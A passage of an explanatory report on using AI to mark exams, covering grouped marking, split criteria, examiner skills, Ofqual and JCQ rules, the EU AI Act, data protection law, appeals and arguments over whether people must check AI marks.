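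Most of this saving comes from having only the AI mark some of the scripts, as in a sample check. If the AI ranks a good script too low, adjusting the whole scale doesn't correct its rank. In a mock exam, a teacher who knows the pupils can at least question a surprising mark.

### One decision for many similar answers

Grouped marking takes advantage of the fact that many candidates write nearly the same thing. It typically works like this:

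1. Software measures how similar the answers to a question are, either by comparing their words or by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It puts similar answers into groups, often with smaller groups inside them.
3. An examiner looks through a group and chooses one mark for it.
4. The software gives that mark to every answer in the group.
5. The examiner separately marks any answers that don't belong.

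The software only has to judge which answers are alike, not what each one is worth. Williamson reports that such methods have worked very well where marks depend on specific concepts. They suit a one-sentence science answer much better than our geography paragraph, because few candidates would write paragraphs similar enough to deserve the same mark for the same reasons.

Basu (2016) presented results from Powergrading, a grouping system developed at Microsoft. He compared the number of different answers to each question with the number of marking actions that three graders would need:

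| Question | Different answers | Actions needed by the three graders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 2, 1 and 2 |
| 7 | 395 | 16, 12 and 11 |
| 13 | 367 | 75, 54 and 50 |
| 3 | 586 | 80, 87 and 145 |

The ten questions in his results had 2,532 different answers in total, and the graders would need an average of 301 actions. That is about 12% as many actions as answers, but marking wouldn't necessarily take 88% less time, because an examiner needs longer to look through a group than to mark one short answer.

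In *Divide and Correct*, Brooks, Vanderwende and Jacobs tested a screen that let teachers read and mark large groups of answers together. Basu reports that 21 participants thought it was faster than an ordinary list and four thought the list was faster, but these are impressions rather than timings.

Suppose one question has 16,667 short answers, which take 20 seconds each to mark by hand, or 93 hours in total. The software puts 12,000 of them into 200 groups, and an examiner spends five minutes on each group, which takes 17 hours. Marking the other 4,667 answers by hand takes 26 hours. The total is 43 hours, a saving of 54%, not counting any fixed effort. The groups average 60 answers, so the examiner has only about five seconds for each answer.

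A single wrong decision can do much more damage than in ordinary marking. If the examiner misreads the mark scheme and rejects a group of 500 correct answers, 500 candidates lose the mark. But the mistake is easier to correct, because one new decision restores all 500 marks. Candidates who gave equivalent answers also get the same mark, which is not certain when different examiners mark them.

Bad grouping is harder to notice. "Plants take in carbon dioxide and release oxygen" contains the same words as "plants take in oxygen and release carbon dioxide". Suppose that, on a question about photosynthesis, the software groups 475 answers of the first kind with 25 of the second. An examiner who reads 10 at random has a 60% chance of seeing only correct ones. If the examiner then accepts the whole group, 25 candidates get a mark they don't deserve. Reading about 60 would reduce that chance to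 roughly 5%, but it would also use up much of the time saved.

Research on short answers suggests that mixed groups are common. *Semi-Supervised Clustering for Short Answer Scoring* reports that marks based on automatic grouping reached a kappa, a measure related to QWK, of 0.504. When people guided the grouping, for example by saying which pairs of answers belonged together, kappa rose to 0.566. Both figures are too low for a board to give every answer in a group the same mark without checking for exceptions.

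A board can test the groups before relying on them. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) describes checking whether pairs of solutions that the software rates as more similar also have closer human marks, and whether the solutions in each group have similar marks. The researchers used human marks only for these checks, not to form the groups, so the software could not learn from the marks it was supposed to match. A board that already had human marks for part of the exam could run the same checks.

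### Dividing the criteria

Some questions test several things at once. An essay might have 24 marks for content and 16 for accurate writing. A person could mark the content while the AI marked the spelling, punctuation and grammar. Every candidate would get the same mixture of human and AI marking, which would avoid the unfairness that routing can cause.

The usual justification is that people can understand an argument, while software can apply a rule the same way every time. But a board should test this assumption before relying on it. In New Zealand's writing test, the AI's exact agreement with human markers was lowest on grammar, spelling and punctuation, the criterion a board might have been most inclined to give it.

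Williamson warns of double credit, which happens when one quality earns marks under two criteria meant to be separate. Suppose two candidates have equally good ideas, but one writes more fluently. The AI correctly gives that candidate 3 more marks for writing. The examiner, impressed by the fluent sentences, also gives 2 more for content. The candidates end up 5 marks apart when they should be 3 apart. Poor spelling can lower both marks in the same way.

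A single examiner who marks both criteria can also reward good writing twice, but can see both marks and reconsider. When an examiner and an AI mark one criterion each, each may be marking without information about what the other has rewarded. A board could test for double credit by correcting the spelling and grammar in a set of essays without changing their ideas, then giving the corrected versions to examiners who haven't seen the originals. If the corrected versions get more marks for content than the originals did, writing quality is affecting both criteria.

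Divided marking saves little time when the examiner still has to read the whole response. Suppose the two minutes consist of 60 seconds reading, 40 seconds judging the content and 20 seconds judging the writing. Giving the writing criterion to the AI saves a sixth of the time, or about 11% once the usual fixed effort is included. The board would still need to check a sample of the AI's marks for writing, because nobody has checked them.

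### Do people need to keep marking?

One argument for human marking is that people learn to judge responses by marking them, so a board that gave most of the work to AI might eventually lack people who could check it. Williamson raises this as a risk and cites the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's argument that people need to remain able to assess automated decisions in case the system fails.

If boards sent people only 20% of responses and kept the number per contract the same, they would need about 15,000 examiner contracts instead of the 73,000 that Ofqual counted for summer 2025. Schools would also lose some of the knowledge of standards that teachers gain from marking exams and bring back to their pupils. Bauckham (2026) says in *Ofqual boss* that teachers who leave classroom marking to AI are one step removed from the understanding they gain by reading students' work.

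Williamson gives no measurement of how quickly examiners lose their skill or how much marking they need to keep it. The risk is plausible, but it doesn't follow that a person must mark every response. If 500 examiners each marked 100 of the million responses, it would take 1,667 hours in total, or 5% of the time needed to mark everything by hand. These could be the responses the board needs for validation and random checks, so the practice might add little work.

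However, routing sends examiners mainly doubtful answers, so they could lose their sense of what ordinary work looks like. Marking a random selection of responses blind would give them better practice.

Being able to replace the AI in an emergency costs much more. If the AI failed just before results day, the 500 examiners, each working 10 hours a week, would need almost seven weeks to mark all one million responses. Keeping thousands more people trained and available would use up some of the savings from AI, and many might not agree to stay on call for work they rarely got. A board could instead plan to delay results or keep a second AI system ready, but that system might share the first one's faults.

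Standards also change as subjects and teaching change. An AI trained on past marks would apply an older standard to later exams, Williamson points out, so experienced people would still have to decide when that standard was out of date. She suggests other ways to keep teachers involved in assessment, such as professional development, but doubts that schools would protect the time and money for it once exams no longer depended on their help.

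## What law, regulators and appeals require of human checking

The amount of human checking an exam needs depends partly on where it takes place and who marks it. In England, Ofqual's rules bind the exam boards, while schools that mark coursework follow guidance from the boards' joint body. The European Union regulates AI marking systems directly. Data protection law in the EU and the UK also gives candidates rights over important decisions that a computer makes alone.

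### Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker

In September 2023 Ofqual wrote to every awarding organisation it regulates to say that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons: its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and an AI marker's possible bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency could make marking unfair. Ofqual called the second reason precautionary. Awarding organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year, and Ofqual didn't want them to use untested technology where results matter most.

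Better AI would weaken only the precautionary reason for requiring human judgement. Even if an AI marker proved accurate and fair on a particular exam, the requirement would still apply until Ofqual changed its rules.

That requirement rests on Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications quotes in its notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Under this definition, an assessor is a person who marks or reviews marking, using set criteria to judge what a learner has achieved. A reviewer who reads our candidate's geography paragraph and applies the mark scheme could fit this description. A person who approves the AI's mark after 15 seconds has hardly judged the paragraph against any criteria.

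Some automatic marking falls outside the ban because Ofqual doesn't count it as AI. If experts set fixed rules that the software cannot depart from, as with a program that gives one mark for "oxygen", people have already made the judgement.

Ofqual published a new version of its policy on 16 July 2026. In its announcement, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, Ofqual confirmed that its regulatory approach has not changed.

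### What the ban leaves undecided

Fully automated marking clearly breaks the rule. Whether routing breaks it depends on whether the rule bars AI from being the sole marker of a single response or only of a candidate's whole exam. If the software accepts the AI's mark for the geography paragraph, the AI is the only marker of that response. But if the board sends 20% of responses to people, examiners will read about eight of a typical candidate's 40 responses, so the AI is not the only marker of the candidate's exam.

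Williamson uses stricter wording in one place, writing that AI would not comply as the "sole or primary marker". An AI that marks 80% of responses is surely the primary marker. Full review might not comply either, because Williamson lists human second marking of every response as one way to supervise an AI primary marker. Parallel marking is much safer if the examiner's mark is the one that counts.

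Williamson also lists second marking of some responses and expert monitoring of the statistics. She is considering what might work if the rules allowed AI as the primary marker, and leaves open which of these measures would be enough. Specifying only the percentage of responses to check would not settle that question, because the 20% that the AI marked with the least confidence would contain more errors than a random 20% but reveal less about the rest.

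### A stricter rule for coursework

Teachers mark some coursework themselves before the exam board checks a sample of it. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards, says in *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) that schools may let teachers use AI to help with this marking. A human assessor must still review all of the work in full and decide what mark it deserves, whatever the AI's output. Under *Using AI with confidence*, a guide from City & Guilds, another awarding organisation, assessors are fully accountable for marks they give with AI help.

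The guidance rules out routing, sample checks and quick reviews in which the teacher only asks whether the AI's mark looks reasonable. A teacher who follows it still does nearly all the work of marking by hand, so most of any time saved has to be on writing comments or keeping records.

The permission caused a dispute in November 2026. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reports that Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, called it preposterous. He objected that teachers had no training in AI marking and could use any chatbot they liked. JCQ replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking.

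Van Reyk's objection has some merit, because a teacher who sees the chatbot's mark first can read every page and still be influenced by that mark. The exam board's sample could show that a school marks too generously or harshly overall, but it would be less likely to show that the teacher had deferred to a chatbot on particular pieces of work.

### Exam marking under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the developer of a "high-risk" system (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include evaluating learning outcomes. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses students' work and proposes grades for exams that count towards a final evaluation. An AI marker is therefore in scope even if a person approves every mark.

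The AI Act makes exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists several, including those for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work or detect patterns in decisions. The exception for detecting patterns might cover AQA's plan to use AI marks to find examiners who mark unusually, but the Act requires that the system not replace or influence the examiner's finished assessment without proper human review.

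Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* reproduces the central duty, which is to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
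- stop the system.

Article 26 adds that the deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An examiner who needed a manager's permission to change an AI mark would lack authority. The Act sets no minimum time for a review, but an examiner without time to read the responses could make little use of the power to override.

None of these duties requires a person to confirm each mark. By contrast, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for exam marks, so routing or a sample check could probably satisfy it, provided that people could find faults and stop wrong marks before results came out. A board would still have to show that this was enough for the exam in question, since the Act ties the amount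 of oversight to the risk and the system's autonomy.

An exam board may find it difficult to show that its human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with such a requirement. An inspector can see that the screen has an override button, but not whether reviewers trust the AI too readily. Planting errors in the AI's marks would give the board some evidence of whether they do.

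These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the date for Annex III systems is now 2 December 2027, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements.

The EU AI Act doesn't govern exams taken in England. But it can apply to organisations outside the EU when people use an AI system's output inside the EU, so a British board that used AI to mark international GCSEs taken in Spain might have to comply.

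### Decisions that a computer makes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A school-leaving grade can decide whether someone gets a university place, so it very probably has such an effect.

Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis for a compulsory exam because candidates cannot freely refuse. A government that wanted fully automated marking would do better to pass a law allowing it.

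A process that includes a person can still fall under Article 22. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. By analogy, a court might treat the AI mark as the decision if reviewers approve almost every mark without reading the response.

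The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive version. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For most data, an organisation may make significant decisions this way if it tells the people affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health or religious belief, which candidates sometimes reveal in their answers.

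When organisations judge whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful, the Act requires them to consider how far they reached the decision by profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count. The Act doesn't specify how many minutes a person must spend or how many responses they must check.

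Much depends on whether "the decision" is a mark or a grade. The mark for one response rarely has a significant effect, so the grade seems the better choice. With routing, people would mark some responses from almost every candidate. If each candidate had 40 responses and 20% of all responses went to examiners independently, only about one candidate in 7,500 would have no responses read by an examiner. If examiners read only the sample of 1,825 responses from a million, about 93% of such candidates would have none read.

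A board might reply that people wrote the mark scheme, monitored the statistics and set the grade boundaries. Ofqual made a similar argument in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and it used a statistical model to calculate grades. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, Ofqual said this was not automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff were involved. The argument is weaker if people check only a sample of the AI's marking, because most candidates would get a grade from answers that nobody had read, whereas teachers in 2020 had at least assessed each student.

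The table applies each set of rules to the main arrangements. Its entries are interpretations of the rules' wording, and a regulator or court could decide differently.

| Rules | Full review | Routing | Sample check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofqual, for exam boards | Uncertain, because the AI may still be the primary marker | Not allowed if the AI is the primary marker | Not allowed |
| JCQ, for school-marked work | Allowed if the teacher reads everything and decides the mark | Not allowed | Not allowed |
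| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Allowed if reviewers can really overrule the AI | Probably allowed with effective oversight | Possibly allowed, but harder to defend |
| EU GDPR | Not solely automated if reviewers really decide | Uncertain, because people mark only part of each exam | Solely automated for most candidates, so an exception must apply |
| UK data protection law | Not solely automated if the review is meaningful | Uncertain | Solely automated for most candidates, but usually allowed with safeguards |

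In England, data protection law is therefore the looser limit. Even if it allowed a sample check, Ofqual's rule would not.

### Appeals as a check after the event

A review of marking is also human checking, but it happens only when somebody asks. Schools normally apply for their pupils, and private candidates can apply themselves. The board usually charges a fee and refunds it if the grade changes. Because a review can lower a grade, the candidate must consent. A school that is still dissatisfied can appeal to the board, and then ask Ofqual to check whether the board followed proper procedures.

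Checking on request takes much less time than full review. Schools challenged 4.6% of grades in summer 2025. If they challenged the same share in the million-response example, and a reviewer spent two minutes on every response from those candidates, the reviews would take about 1,530 hours. But candidates might be more likely to challenge a mark from a machine. If challenges rose to 20% of grades, the reviews would take 6,667 hours, the same time as sending 20% of responses to examiners in the first place.

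Appeals rarely reveal generous errors. A candidate who got too many marks has no reason to complain, and might lose the grade by doing so. Suppose routing leaves 20,000 AI errors, half of them too harsh and half too generous, and candidates successfully challenge one in ten of the harsh ones. The board corrects 1,000 marks and 19,000 errors remain. Every correction is upwards, so a board that judged its AI marker by appeals alone would think the marker was harsh, even though its errors were balanced.

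Schools also differ in how often they request reviews. Suppose AI marking errors leave 100 candidates a grade too low at each of two large school groups. One group challenges half of these grades and the other challenges a tenth. If the reviews find every error, 50 candidates get the right grade in the first group and only 10 in the second. The difference might reflect money, staff time or parents' confidence about complaining. Human marking has the same problem, but routing could add to it if some candidates' work is less likely to reach an examiner during initial marking.

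With AI marking, though, one school's appeal can help candidates elsewhere, because the same fault may have affected similar answers across the country. Ofqual's general rules already require a board that discovers a failure through an appeal to take reasonable steps to find and help other affected learners. In Massachusetts, one teacher's query led to corrections in 145 districts.

Under UK data protection law, a candidate whose grade is decided solely by automated means must be able to obtain human intervention. A paid review that only the school can request might not meet that requirement, particularly if the school refuses to request one.

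### What a reviewer needs to justify an AI mark

Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs in January 2026 that appeals would be complex and difficult if AI were the primary marker, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He thought candidates should be able to ask why they got a mark. Ofqual made the same point in its blog that month and warned that an AI's explanation may be unreliable, unavailable or hard to interpret.

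Explaining how an AI produced a mark is different from justifying the mark. For the geography paragraph, a reviewer can justify 5 out of 6 by showing how the answer meets the mark scheme, without knowing anything about the software. Reviews of human marking similarly don't depend on the original examiner remembering why they chose a 5.

The cause matters more once the reviewer finds a mistake, because the board then has to work out who else it affected. For that, it should keep:

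- the scan of the original answer, as well as any typed version the AI used
- the mark scheme and any later clarifications
- the AI's mark, its confidence and any evidence it cited
- the version of the model and the exact instructions
- a record of whether a person saw the mark, and whether they read the answer first.

Ofqual's rule that a review should not replace one legitimate mark with another protects any reasonable exercise of academic judgement. A reviewer who would have given a paragraph 5 marks should normally leave an examiner's mark of 4 alone. If an AI gave the 4 and no person saw it, nobody exercised academic judgement that the reviewer could respect.

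The board could have the reviewer mark the response afresh. This would be easy to defend to the candidate, but it would give those who appeal a second chance that others don't get, which the present rule is meant to prevent. Or the board could give AI marks the same leeway as human ones. Candidates would then have to accept a borderline mark that no person had chosen. Ofqual would need to settle this before boards could rely on AI marks alone.

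Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation if they believe that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their fundamental rights or certain other interests. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The AI's comments would probably not be enough if they left out whether a person had reviewed the mark.

### Academic judgement at universities

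UK universities set and mark their own exams, so Ofqual's ban doesn't cover their degrees. In England and Wales, universities also have a legal protection that AI marking could weaken. Students there can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 prevents it from considering matters of academic judgement. A student can complain that the university lost an essay or broke its own rules, but not that an essay deserved 68 instead of 62.

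Jim Dickinson's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, October 2026) argues that this protection depends on an expert having looked at the work. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a judgement doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. The OIA can investigate whether an expert formed an opinion at all, because that is a question of fact.

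Dickinson's argument is strongest against full review. A lecturer who signs off an AI's mark of 62 without thinking it through may not have exercised academic judgement. If the lecturer does think it through, much of the time saving is lost.

An OIA case from July 2025 suggests how such a dispute might go. An MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to the output of an AI detection tool. Dickinson points out that a marker who had officially used AI would have to give a different account.

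The risk seems limited. A university could protect itself by having lecturers record a provisional mark and their reasons before they see the AI's mark, as in the dual marking that Jisc describes. Without that record, the OIA might find the process unfair and recommend that an academic mark the work again, but it would have no reason to choose a mark itself. Automatic marking of fixed-answer questions carries less risk, because a person made the academic judgement when writing the answer key.

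Exam boards, like universities, ask candidates to accept a debatable mark because a qualified person chose it. Neither can give that reason for an AI mark that nobody has checked.

### Whether human checking matters only for accuracy

If human checking is only a way to reduce errors, a board should drop it wherever it doesn't reduce them. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people hold AI to a stricter standard than they hold each other. People cannot observe the mental processes behind their own decisions, and the reasons they give may be constructed afterwards, yet courts and employers accept those reasons. They argue it is therefore unfair to reject an AI system because nobody can fully describe its inner workings.

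Exam marking gives them some good evidence. Examiners often depart from the definitive mark, especially in English, and they don't normally explain their marks to the candidate. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* similarly argues that human markers get tired and their standards drift, so AI should be judged on whether it can improve marking, not on whether it is perfect. The association's members include technology providers, which have an interest in AI being adopted.

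A double standard could also harm candidates. If examiners are wrong 5% of the time, sending them 20% of the million responses and leaving the rest to AI produces 30,000 wrong marks, compared with 50,000 if examiners mark everything. A board that insisted on human marking would then accept 20,000 extra errors for a reason other than accuracy.

Jocelyn Maclure replies in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021) that this argument compares a machine with a lone human mind. People who make important decisions in public life work within institutions that train and supervise them, require them to give reasons, and hear appeals. These safeguards exist partly because human minds are opaque and fallible. On this view, an AI marker should be compared with the whole examining system, including its training, seeds, senior examiners and reviews.

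Maclure is right about the comparison, but that doesn't mean a person must read every response. Most of the safeguards around examiners check the marks they give rather than how they reached them. A board can test an AI marker with seeds, have people re-mark a random sample, and withdraw it if it fails. The board would also need some way to notice a faulty mark scheme, which a human examiner could query.

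Maclure also holds that when a decision affects people's basic interests, they are owed reasons they can understand and challenge. In an exam, a published mark scheme and a human reviewer can provide much of this. This works best on points-based questions, where the reviewer can show which points are missing. On an essay, choosing between two levels takes an overall judgement, and a candidate may reasonably want a person to make it.

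Someone also has to be accountable for wrong grades. The exam board can be, unlike an AI, because it chose the AI marker and issued the grades. Naming an individual reviewer adds little accountability if that person had 15 seconds to check each response, and it may hide the board's responsibility by giving the board somebody else to blame.

Aloisi (2023) goes further than most in *AI and exam marking*, where, as AQA's head of research and development, he recalled having argued that AI systems could not be good markers or reviewers of marking even when accurate. If he is right, greater accuracy alone could never justify AI marking. In a summer 2026 speech, reported by Dyson (2026) in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, Bauckham criticised AI for making mistakes, hallucinating and reflecting biases, all of which developers could reduce. He also said that "we must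 remain in charge", an objection that a more accurate model would not resolve.

Ofqual's other argument is that candidates have good reason to expect human marking. Students spend years preparing for exams on the understanding that trained people will mark their work, and Ofqual describes high-stakes qualifications as a social contract. This is a strong reason not to introduce AI marking halfway through a course. It is a weaker reason to ban it permanently, since candidates expect human marking partly because the rules require it. If a board announced the change before a two-year course began and explained how candidates could get a human review, later candidates would have different expectations.

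Students might still distrust the results. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, cites studies from South Africa and South Korea that found students were often wary of AI grading. Dickinson cautions that a simple survey question leaves out whether people would be involved and what the alternative would cost. Students might object to an AI that marks alone but accept one that checks examiners' marking.

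In January 2020 Ofqual invited schools in England to submit essays for research on AI marking. That summer's calculated A-level grades caused a public outcry, and the prime minister blamed a "mutant algorithm". Raconteur's *Questioning the role of AI in exam marking* reports that the row put the AI study on hold, even though the algorithm used ordinary statistics and did not mark essays.
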